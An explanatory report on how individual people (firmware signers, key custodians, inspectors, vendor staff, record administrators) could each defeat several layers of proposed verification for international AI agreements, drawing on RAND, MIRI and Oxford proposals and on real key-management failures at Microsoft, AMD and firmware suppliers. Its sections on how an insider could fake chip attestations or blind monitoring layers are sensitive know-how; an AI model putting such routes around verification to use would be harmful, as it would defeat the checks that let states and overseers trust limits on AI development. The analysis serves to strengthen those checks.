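# Human single points of failure in AI verification: key custodians, inspectors and vendor staff

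## What is a human single point of failure in AI verification?

A human single point of failure is a person, or a group acting as one, whose failure alone defeats one or more checks. Engineers use "single point of failure" for a component whose breakdown stops a whole system. In AI verification, the checks establish whether states and companies are keeping an agreement to limit AI. The people in question sign the software that controls AI chips, hold cryptographic keys, inspect data centres or maintain the equipment inside them.

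No government has settled what such an agreement would limit, but researchers have made many proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists rules that states might want to check, such as requiring developers to test their most powerful models regularly for dangerous capabilities, disclose how much computation went into training them, or hold back a model that poses unmanageable risks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Much of this work focuses on hardware. Chips are physical objects, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager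 and colleagues, considers them easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. The RAND paper covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

In computer security terms, the prover is the party that must show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be another government or an international body. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. In a bilateral AI agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both prover and verifier.

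At the end of 2026, no treaty regime of this kind is in operation. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In late November their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Research has gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the vast majority of the approaches it reviewed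 would first need years of research and development. Nobody has therefore seen an inspector or a key holder fail inside an AI treaty regime. The evidence on such failures comes from nuclear and chemical inspection, internet key management, hospitals and laboratory experiments, and it applies to AI only in part.

### Six layers of verification

A prover can cheat in four ways, and Baker and colleagues give the verifier a matching goal for each. The prover may misreport what its chips computed. It may truthfully report something the rules forbid and hope that nobody notices. It may run unreported work in a data centre the verifier knows about, or in one it doesn't. A rational cheat takes the route least likely to be detected, so a regime is roughly as strong as the goal it meets least well.

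The RAND paper proposes redundancy as the answer to single points of failure. Baker and colleagues identify six verification layers, each a way of checking compliance that should work even if the others fail. In its full form, each layer covers all four kinds of cheating.

| Layer | How it would check compliance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved low-level software, which can log what they compute | Severe hardware security problems, including suppliers whom the verifier does not trust |
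| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
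| Interviews | The verifier questions employees and looks for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues call these six approaches "largely independent", but acknowledge that some rely on others. Chips that refuse to run forbidden work, for example, would guard against hidden data centres only after someone had found the chip factories and perhaps the older chips, probably by non-technical means and satellite images. The approaches can also strengthen one another. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told the RAND team that many people in a company would by default learn of a change to an existing chip design, so a state that tampered with its chips would create potential whistleblowers.

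Stacking verification mechanisms is worthwhile if they fail independently. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, and so a 1% chance of getting past both. That calculation no longer holds if one person can defeat both mechanisms. The RAND paper sensibly sorts mechanisms into layers by their technical assumptions and trade-offs, but two layers with nothing technical in common may still depend on the same technician.

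### Keys, firmware and attestation

Several of the layers rely on cryptography. An organisation uses a signing key, which is a secret number, to mark data or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or device) as authentic. Anyone with the matching public key can check the mark but cannot forge it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer derives from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string.

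Suppose a chip vendor finishes version 7 of its firmware, which makes AI chips keep a log of their work. An employee submits the file for signature. The signing key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs the file without revealing the key to the employee. When a chip in a data centre starts, it checks the signature and refuses any firmware that lacks one, a feature called secure boot. The chip then takes the fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded and signs it with its own private key. This signed statement about the device's hardware and software is an attestation. The verifier compares the fingerprint in it with the reference measurement, the published fingerprint of the approved version 7. If the two match, the verifier concludes that the chip is keeping its log.

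Nothing in this chain tests whether the vendor staff who approved version 7 and published its fingerprint acted honestly. The HSM does not help, because it guards the key against theft but still signs what an authorised person submits. Its protection against theft is also incomplete. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had been able to break the guarantees of every HSM they had got their hands on.

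A custodian is a person who holds a cryptographic key, a share of one, or the card or safe combination that gives access to it.

### Four ways for a person to fail

A person is a single point of failure because of their position, so a custodian who can approve firmware alone is one even if perfectly honest. An engineer at an AI company who keeps quiet about a violation is usually not one, because coworkers may still speak up. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but warned that automation could reduce the number of people involved and so leave fewer potential whistleblowers. A group can also be a single point of failure. If the same state or employer can command five custodians, they count as one person for this purpose.

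The most familiar failure is disloyalty, where an insider sells a signature or deliberately overlooks a device, for money or out of conviction. In a footnote about jointly guarded computing centres, Baker and colleagues say that bribery might get secrets past the guards, but add that provers already accept such risks in their own data centres.

Coercion works on people who would rather not take part. Harack and colleagues describe how a state could privately threaten potential whistleblowers or their loved ones, and the same threat would work on a custodian. Coercion can also be legal. Harack and colleagues list laws that require particular kinds of action among the ordinary legal controls on personnel. If a government used such a law to order a citizen to sign a doctored file, that person would break the agreement by obeying domestic law, and the same government's background check would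 find nothing wrong with them.

A person can cause verification to fail by mistake, without any adversary. An inspector might miscount, or a tired signer might approve the wrong build. The scale of AI hardware makes such errors more serious. There are millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues judge that fully inspecting all of them at short intervals would be infeasible. Inspectors would have to work partly from random samples, so a mistake about one sampled machine would affect their conclusions about the many machines it represents.

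The last form is absence or loss. A custodian may die, resign, be unable to get a visa or forget a combination. The regime then lacks a signature it needs, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

### False passes and blocked checks

These failures can cause a false pass, in which the verifier accepts a violation as compliance, or a blocked check, in which the verifier can no longer carry out the check. Disloyalty and coercion most obviously lead to false passes, and absence to blocked checks, but a disloyal custodian can also block a check by destroying a key, and an honest inspector can cause a false pass by mistake.

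Baker and colleagues at RAND discuss a design that shows how a blocked check might arise. AI chips would lose much of their function without a periodic licence. In one version, a small, known set of the prover's own chips would grant the licences while the verifier monitored all communication with them. Sabotage of those few chips would deny the prover its licences, so the team suggests keeping backups in highly secure locations. The verifier would have to monitor the backups too, since an unmonitored one could license a hidden data centre.

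A blocked check also does political damage. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A lost key may look much like a refusal, so an honest prover that loses one can come under suspicion, and a dishonest prover can claim a lost key to excuse a refusal. The RAND paper proposes escalating responses to ambiguous findings in general, from requests for clarification, through focused investigations and more intrusive checks, to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. A regime that frequently lost keys would have to use these responses often.

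The two harms should be kept separate because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that each custodian has a 5% chance of being corrupted in a given year and a 5% chance of being unavailable when a signature is due, and that custodians fail independently. With a single custodian, the chance of a false pass and the chance of a blocked check are both 5%. If two custodians must act together, an attacker has to corrupt both, so the chance of a false pass falls to 0.25%. But the absence of either now stops the work, so the chance of a blocked check rises to 9.75%. If either custodian may act alone, the chance of a false pass is 9.75% and the chance of a blocked check is 0.25%. More complex arrangements can lower both risks at once, but only with more custodians and only if those custodians do not act as a bloc.

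### People in the existing proposals

Little has been written about the people who run the checks, even though three of the field's six layers consist of dealings with people. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to the secure implementation of technical verification, but it covers personnel security in a single sentence, alongside physical security for the verifier's hardware and a secure IT system for recording findings. This is partly because the paper is about verification protocols, not which organisations should carry them out.

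The same appendix does discuss two problems that involve people. A chip designer usually has the authority to sign firmware updates, which is dangerous if the verifier does not trust the designer. Baker and colleagues think the parties would then need to revoke the designer's keys. If the designer's reference measurements are suspect, they suggest that the prover and verifier jointly create new ones. Both ideas are sound, but revocation only moves the power to sign to a new holder, whose staff must also be trusted.

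Harack and colleagues discuss controls on the prover's employees, including background checks, bans on parallel employment, and limits on travel and contact. They doubt that a prover could demonstrate that it applies only these controls, because a state could always add covert loyalty tests and threats. They conclude that the effort may be better spent on monitoring hardware, since it is comparatively easy to list every cutting-edge AI chip but extremely difficult to list everyone who could know a given fact.

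The closest case Harack and colleagues discuss is the assessor, a person who examines a prover's code, data or models inside a closed facility and reports only "yes" or "no" on whether they comply. To protect the prover's secrets, an assessor might afterwards be banned from working for any state or leading AI company for some years, or in extreme cases have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most scenarios. These controls are meant to stop an assessor from leaking secrets, not from taking a bribe to report "yes" instead of "no". If no one else had examined the same material, the false pass would stand.

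The MIRI work gives people a larger role because it treats them as a substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access to data centres can often replace technical mechanisms. Their main security worry about chips that report their own location is that someone might extract a private key from the chip itself and fake the reports. In MIRI's plain-language *Summary* of that work, international inspectors count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras. The *Summary* does not cover who would vet the inspectors, or whether the same inspectors might do all four jobs.

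## Which people do several layers rely on at once?

One can find the people several layers rely on by listing the roles in a regime and asking which layers would give a false pass if the person in each role failed. The answer depends on the regime. Suppose a prover has declared a large data centre and secretly uses some of its chips to train a forbidden model. Four layers guard against this: on-chip attestation, network taps, sealed enclosures and site visits.

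### Four layers at one data centre

The first layer is attestation by the chips themselves, whose approved firmware logs their work.

The second layer is network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster. The taps compute fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later challenge the prover to submit the data behind some of them for a confidential check. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar challenge, in which the prover must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. Neither design requires one side to trust the other's processors, but someone must still build the taps and make sure no cable bypasses them. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System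 Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, relies on access controls, guards and inspectors for the wiring.

For the third layer, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that can read everything going into and out of the chip. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the private key the device uses to sign its claims. A simpler enclosure has seals that show an inspector whether anyone has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, proposes starting with the simpler kind, within one to three years. It also says that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available.

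The fourth layer is the inspectors' visit, with its chip counts and checks for tampering.

The table below assumes that the taps run updatable firmware, as the guarantee processor does, and that one vendor signs the firmware for both chips and taps. A single vendor is plausible because Nvidia already makes both AI chips and network cards, and *Technical Options* treats network cards as a strong candidate for housing the guarantee processor.

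| Role | On-chip attestation | Network taps | Sealed enclosures | Site visits | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signer | Published | Published | – | – | Baker and colleagues; Petrie and colleagues |
| Holder of attestation keys | Published | Inferred | Inferred (key erasure) | – | Scher and Thiergart |
| Publisher of reference measurements | Published | Inferred | – | – | Baker and colleagues |
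| Maintenance engineer | – | Published | Published (seals) | – | Cankaya; *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| Builder of monitoring devices | – | Published | Published | – | Baker and colleagues; Petrie and colleagues |
| Inspector | Published (seals) | Published | Published (seals) | Published | Baker and colleagues; Cankaya; MIRI |
| Data analyst | Published | Published | Inferred (key erasure) | – | Baker and colleagues; Cankaya and colleagues |
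| Administrator of the verifier's records | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Baker and colleagues, who mention only the need for a secure records system |

An entry means a failure in that role could let the forbidden training past that layer unless someone repeats the work. The prover can do the tampering itself, so the person in the role often only has to let it pass. "Published" means a proposal describes the layer as depending on that function, and "inferred" means the dependence follows from how the layer works. In every row, the step from a function to a single person is inferred. Entries marked "seals" or "key erasure" apply only to that kind of enclosure.

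In the table, the inspector appears under on-chip attestation because chips that show signs of tampering are useful only if someone checks for those signs. Baker and colleagues therefore call for random inspections unless the chips are tamper-proof. The key holder appears under sealed enclosures because a device that has erased its key can no longer sign anything, and the missing signatures reveal the tampering. Someone able to certify a new key for the opened device could hide this by letting it sign again. The analyst may be a program, since Baker and colleagues consider fixed software tests and AI auditors as well as human auditors. With fixed tests, whoever writes them takes the analyst's place in the table.

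The administrator could mark a failed check as passed. In Cankaya's design, both parties store the fingerprints from the taps, but the prover's copy is no safeguard if the prover is cheating.

### The smallest sets of people

A set of people defeats the whole regime if every column contains an entry for at least one of them. With seals, the inspector and the administrator each have an entry in all four columns, so each can defeat all four layers alone and is a single point of failure. No other role has an entry under site visits, so every set that defeats the regime must include at least one of these two.

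The finding about inspectors is firmer than the one about administrators, because the inspector's entries are all published and the administrator's are all inferred. However, it assumes a single inspector or a team whose members act together. Cankaya suggests that a prover might insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, to protect its secrets. This could also protect the verifier against a bribed inspector.

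Two changes would remove both single points of failure, the inspector and the administrator. Using enclosures that erase their keys would remove the inspector's entries under attestation and enclosures. Keeping two separately administered copies of the verifier's records, and comparing them regularly, would remove the administrator's row. Defeating the regime would then take at least two people, either an inspector and a key holder or an inspector and an analyst. If only published entries are counted, it would take three: an inspector, a builder of monitoring devices, and one of the four others with a published entry under attestation.

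Seals are likely to be ready before dependable key-erasing enclosures, so an early regime would rely most heavily on its inspectors.

Redundant equipment can remove more entries from the table. Cankaya argues that no single chain of trust should support the system, and proposes taps with no programmable parts, which would remove the firmware signer's entry under taps. Each tap would ideally combine several simple devices from different supply chains, so that one dishonest builder could not easily falsify the result. At least three separately sourced computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would repeat the analysis and release a result only if they agree. These measures reduce dependence on signers, builders and analysts, but do little to reduce dependence on inspectors, because the design treats physical security as a prerequisite and how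 to install the taps securely is still an open question.

### Counting people who can act as one

One employer's staff may fill several of these roles, though this report has so far treated each role as a separate person with separate loyalties. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that frameworks for auditing algorithms define independence as having no contractual or financial conflict. By that standard, a vendor employee who publishes reference measurements is not an independent check on the colleague who signed the firmware.

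Suppose the vendor employs the signer, the key holder and the publisher, and also builds the taps and enclosures. Its staff then have published entries under attestation, taps and enclosures. Counting only published entries, the three people needed even with key erasure and duplicate records are reduced to two parties, the vendor and an inspector.

The verifier's own staff form another group. If one agency employs both the inspectors and the analysts, a manager who directs both could defeat all four layers even in the improved regime, though this conclusion depends on the analyst's entry under enclosures, which is inferred. Baker and colleagues raise the option of transferring the power to approve firmware from an untrusted vendor to the verifier, which would put another role under that manager.

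Grouping people by the government that can direct them has the largest effect. Baker and colleagues consider a prover whose hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude because their government coordinates them. Cankaya makes the same worst-case assumption about both sides. Suppose the United States is the prover, China is the verifier and the vendor is American. A US government willing to cheat could direct the signer, the key holder and the publisher, and attestation, taps and enclosures each rely on at least one of them. China would be left with site visits, which one disloyal Chinese inspector would compromise.

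If China were the prover and the vendor were still the same American company, the vendor's staff would belong to the verifier's bloc. They would have little reason to help China cheat, but they could produce a false accusation or block a check. A regime that applies to both countries therefore needs two separate tables, one with each country as the prover.

Shared training can make people fail together even when nobody directs them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. The result applies most directly to analysts who write verification software. It is only a reason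 to suspect that inspectors who took the same course would also make similar mistakes.

Replacing the analysts with AI systems would not necessarily solve this. The same paper describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs from different AI models also failed together. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

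### Whistleblowers and interviewees come from one workforce

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no chips, taps or seals, but both layers rely on the same employees. For an undeclared training run at a known data centre, Baker and colleagues list the AI researchers and engineers involved, the officials who ordered the violation, the staff who deceived the monitoring equipment, and those who oversee or manage the computers. Any whistleblower, and any interviewee with something to reveal, would come from this group. If the prover limits knowledge of the violation to a few loyal people, both layers fail.

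Whistleblowing and employee interviews may take place in the same meeting. To protect whistleblowers from surveillance, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a building the verifier has secured. During an interview there, an employee could check the prover's declarations against what they know. A disloyal interviewer on the verifier's staff could then suppress a deliberate disclosure and overlook an accidental one in the same interview.

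The technical layers also share people with other layers. A maintenance engineer who helps the prover bypass a tap is also one of the people best placed to report the bypass. By recruiting that engineer, the prover both defeats a technical check and removes a potential witness.

### The arithmetic of a shared insider

Suppose three layers each miss a violation 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that one insider keeps all three from detecting the violation, the total rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a probability for an AI verification regime.

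The same method shows which improvements would help most.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer misses the violation |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no shared insider | 0.1% |
| Three layers, 2% chance of an insider who blinds all three | 2.1% |
| A fourth layer that the insider can also blind | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer that the insider cannot blind | 0.2% |
| Three layers, insider risk cut from 2% to 1% | 1.1% |
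| Three layers, two insiders needed, each with an independent 2% risk | 0.14% |
| Three layers, two people who could each blind all three, each with an independent 2% risk | 4.1% |

Each added layer also misses 10% of violations. A fourth layer within the insider's reach barely lowers the total chance of missing a violation, which can't fall below the 2% insider risk. A layer outside that reach cuts the total by about nine-tenths. When a regime has a shared insider, who runs a new layer therefore matters more than its technical quality.

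The calculation may still be too optimistic. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to doubt the starting figure of 0.1%, since layers can share blind spots even without an insider. The 2% figure also depends on the prover deciding whether to cheat without knowing whether it has an insider. Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only attacks that have proved reliable. A prover could likewise wait until it has recruited the inspector before it begins the forbidden training. The share of actual violations that involve an insider could then be far above 2%.

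### What the table misses

The table treats all entries alike, although some people can affect much more of the system than others. An inspector can overlook tampering only at the sites they visit, whereas a firmware signer can affect every chip that installs the update. Some failures are also easier to catch later. Under Cankaya's proposal, the verifier can reanalyze stored fingerprints with better software, so a later analyst may catch what a dishonest one passed. But nobody can re-examine a broken seal once the prover has replaced it.

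The entries concern only false passes. The firmware signer would be prominent in a table of blocked checks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every few months, for example every three, or else stop the chip from operating. If the only authorised signer were unavailable when an update fell due, an honest prover's data centre could halt.

Undocumented access is harder to chart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses enclosures that make a chip unusable after tampering by destroying the key to its firmware. One rogue employee of the chip manufacturer could leak that firmware, and the prover would need to obtain it only once to unlock all its devices. That employee need not hold any of the eight roles, and the same may be true of a contractor who installed the taps or a former administrator whose password still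 works.

Informal influence leaves even fewer traces. A respected engineer with no authority over an inspection may still persuade the inspectors that an anomaly is harmless. This matters because the pool of experts is small. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* names only two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, as having built prototype network taps. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and that they all know one another. The designers overlap as well. Harack and colleagues include co-authors of the RAND paper, the guarantee-processor proposal and MIRI's 2024 report. Such overlap is normal in a young field and is not evidence of bad faith, but reviewers who share assumptions may overlook the same flaw in several layers.

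A verifier could correct part of the table by observing how people work. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they handle during inspection or maintenance. Comparing those records with job descriptions would reveal a technician who services both the taps and the enclosures, or an inspector who always visits the same site, but not a phone call between two old colleagues.

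## What can a chip vendor's signers and engineers change?

A chip vendor's employees influence almost every stage of an attestation, from the factory, where a chip gets its key, to the online service that reports to the verifier whether the chip has passed. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the online stages for the company's AI chips. The stages inside the factory and the chip are easier to follow in *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's specification for an open-source security block that chip makers can build into processors, AI accelerators and network cards. NVIDIA's factory procedure may differ in detail.

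### From the factory to the verdict

Every chip needs a key that no other chip has. In the Caliptra design, a random secret is stored in the chip's fuses, memory cells that a factory can write only once. The chip derives a private key from the secret and sends the matching public key to the vendor's certificate authority, a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the production line. The HSM returns a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.

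A production engineer who controlled this exchange could obtain a certificate for a key that is not inside any chip. Ordinary software could then use the key to imitate a compliant chip, and its attestations would pass the verifier's checks. CHIPS Alliance warns vendors about intermediaries who submit their own certificate requests and about equipment that puts the same secret into several devices, but its specification leaves factory security to the vendor.

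When the chip starts, it checks the vendor's signature on the firmware. An engineer who writes the firmware or a signer who submits it for signature could introduce a version that leaves forbidden work out of the log. An engineer's change usually has to pass code review, but a signer may be able to submit a file that nobody else has seen.

The chip measures its firmware and signs the result without any employee's involvement, but the result depends on earlier design work. Baker and colleagues point out that in secure boot the firmware attests to itself, so a malicious version might hide that it is malicious. To find it, the verifier might have to take chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated tampering. Designers also decide what the chip reports. A Caliptra chip must record in its identity whether its debugging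 functions are on, because some of them expose unencrypted data to an operator. If a designer left out that record, a verifier could not tell from the chip's identity whether debugging was on.

The verifier then checks the signed report. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes this check for the company's Hopper chips. It begins with a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier confirms that the chip's certificate is valid, checks the signature on the report, and compares the measurements of the driver and the chip's built-in firmware with NVIDIA's reference measurements. The developer was asking what the driver measurements cover, which a treaty verifier would also need to know.

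NVIDIA runs a service for each part of this last stage. One publishes the reference measurements, which NVIDIA signs. A second compares them with the chip's report and returns a signed verdict. A third reports whether the certificates involved are still valid. The table outlines what a failure in each role could cause. Most entries are inferences from how the stages work.

| Stage | Vendor staff | Possible false pass | Possible blocked check |
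|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Production engineer; operator of the factory's certificate authority | Software imitates a genuine chip | Genuine chips lack valid certificates |
| Firmware | Firmware engineer; signer | Approved firmware omits forbidden work from its log | A required update never arrives |
| Measurement | Designer of the chip and its start-up code | A chip misreports its own state | Honest chips fail because of a design error |
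| Reference measurements | Publisher | Doctored firmware counts as approved | Honest firmware matches nothing on the list |
| Revocation | Certificate administrator | A stolen key stays valid | Honest chips lose their certificates |
| Verdict | Operator of the online service | A failed chip receives a pass | The service is offline |

Some failures lie between the last two columns. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the certificate behind a reference measurement can be good, revoked or unknown. If the verifier accepts "unknown", an administrator who deletes the record of a revoked certificate can cause a false pass. If the verifier rejects "unknown", a missing record blocks an honest prover.

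### Five statements from one organisation

NVIDIA says that attestation provides "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". This is fair for a customer who rents chips in someone else's data centre, because the confirmation depends on NVIDIA rather than on the data centre's owner. But a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA still receives the device certificate, firmware signature, reference measurement, revocation status and verdict from NVIDIA.

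Comparing a chip's measurements with the reference measurements locally removes only the need for NVIDIA's verdict. Intel, whose Trust Authority service can check NVIDIA chips with locally installed software, notes that the software still gets its reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. The main gain is that checks can run when NVIDIA's verdict service is offline.

The same staff may also be responsible for any network taps in the vendor's network cards. NVIDIA's public service offers reference measurements for AI chips, network cards and switches, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body.

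NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a three-level chain of certificates for network devices, with a root authority at the top and a product-specific authority below it. A thief who steals a lower key may therefore be able to forge reference measurements for only one product. Dividing the keys this way does not protect against whoever controls the root, or against a manager or government with power over all the key holders.

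The vendor also learns who is checking which chips. NVIDIA states that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each chip to provide its attestation service. A disloyal operator could use that information to give false answers about a few selected chips and correct answers about all others. Test queries about the other chips would not detect this.

### RAND's treatment of an untrusted designer

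Hardware security researchers often assume that a chip's manufacturer may be dishonest, but they less often assume this of its designer. Baker and colleagues consider the harder case of a dishonest designer, because a verifier in a rival state might trust neither. They discuss revoking the designer's keys and outline how the verifier and prover could create reference measurements together.

The two sides would emulate the start-up of a compliant machine, using technology that keeps the prover's code confidential, and record the resulting fingerprints. Neither would have to rely on the designer's list. But Baker and colleagues add that such technology is secure only on equipment that the verifier has other reasons to trust. Running the emulation on the same vendor's chips would mean trusting that vendor again.

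Revocation stops a designer from signing repairs as well as malicious updates. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and secure start-up technologies in 2024. Whoever took over the signing would need the designer's source code and enough skilled engineers to fix such flaws promptly.

Issuing new keys also does not change the hardware. The verifier would have to confirm that the disclosed design contains no backdoor and that the manufactured chips match it, for instance by scanning a random sample layer by layer. Some start-up code is permanent, so fixing a flaw in it may require replacing the chip. By the RAND estimate, replacing 4 million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

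### How vendors have lost control of keys

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

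Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that manual process. No automatic alert warned anyone about the age of the keys still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. It also opened business and government mailboxes because Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business keys without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart.

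The US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider took the key when it was created. When the board reported, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023, soon realised that it was inaccurate, and corrected it only in March 2024. The key signed login tokens rather than firmware, so the case is limited evidence of how chips would behave, but it shows that a large vendor can lose a signing key without noticing and that a verifier should keep its own records.

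In the case known as PKfail, carelessness was enough to compromise secure boot on PCs and servers. American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, gave manufacturers test versions of the platform key, which is the master key of secure boot. The test keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace them before selling their products. Many did not, and CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) found that no automatic safeguard stopped them. One of the private keys had leaked, so outsiders could approve their own start-up software on the affected machines.

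The security company Binarly, which disclosed the problem in July 2024, estimated that it affected about 10% of firmware. Users then uploaded 10,095 different firmware images to Binarly's free checking service. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reported untrusted keys in 791 of them, or 7.8%. The images included firmware from enterprise servers, medical devices and voting machines, but users chose what to upload, so they were not a random sample. Publicity seems to have worked, since by May 2025 Binarly had found no affected device among that year's new releases.

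The same company's survey of key failures, Matrosov and Pagani's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), lists several leaks of private keys. In October 2022 someone posted keys on the code-sharing site GitHub that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and it is still unclear whether this was a mistake or an attack. In April 2023 a ransomware group published keys from the manufacturer MSI, including four that affected 116 devices. In 2025 Binarly found two private keys inside a firmware update package for devices made by Clevo. Some of the leaked keys match a fingerprint fused into the hardware, which manufacturers can't easily change. New firmware in 2025 still relied on keys from the earlier leaks.

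A mistake at AMD is more relevant to AI verification because it affected data-centre processors. Google's security team found that AMD's signature check on microcode, the code that defines how a processor carries out its instructions, relied on an example key published in a US government standard. Nspace and spq (2025) described in *EntrySign* how the flaw let them run their own microcode on every AMD processor generation from Zen to Zen 5. According to Ubuntu, a full fix requires updates from computer manufacturers, and attestation for AMD's protected virtual machines remains secure only where operators have installed the necessary firmware.

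The cases from 2026 mostly concern revocation. In July, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified eleven start-up programs that had old vulnerabilities but still carried a valid Microsoft signature. The certificate behind them had expired, but as SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) explains, nobody had revoked the programs, so most systems still accepted them. By October, intruders on Central Asian diplomatic networks had used signed but unrevoked programs to get past secure boot, according to The Hacker News's *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026).

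A revocation also has to reach the device. When the compromise of a certificate authority belonging to the company eMudhra was disclosed on 20 October 2026, engineers worried about internet-connected devices that cannot or do not update. Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, thought the smallest such devices had probably escaped. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sealed monitoring equipment in AI data centres off the internet to prevent spying and sabotage. That might make the equipment harder to reach, and someone might have to carry each new revocation list to the site.

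None of these cases involves a confirmed disloyal signer. The known causes are theft, carelessness and neglect, and Microsoft's loss remains unexplained. Most of the firmware cases come from the PC industry, where many companies pass code and keys to one another. A single AI chip vendor may manage its keys more tightly, but each key would also matter more.

### When a government orders the signature

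On 16 February 2016, a US magistrate judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple was to supply software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. The order allowed Apple to restrict the software to that one phone. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed.

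Apple contested the order and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government withdrew its request on 28 March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The case shows that a government may try to compel a vendor to sign software, but not that it would succeed.

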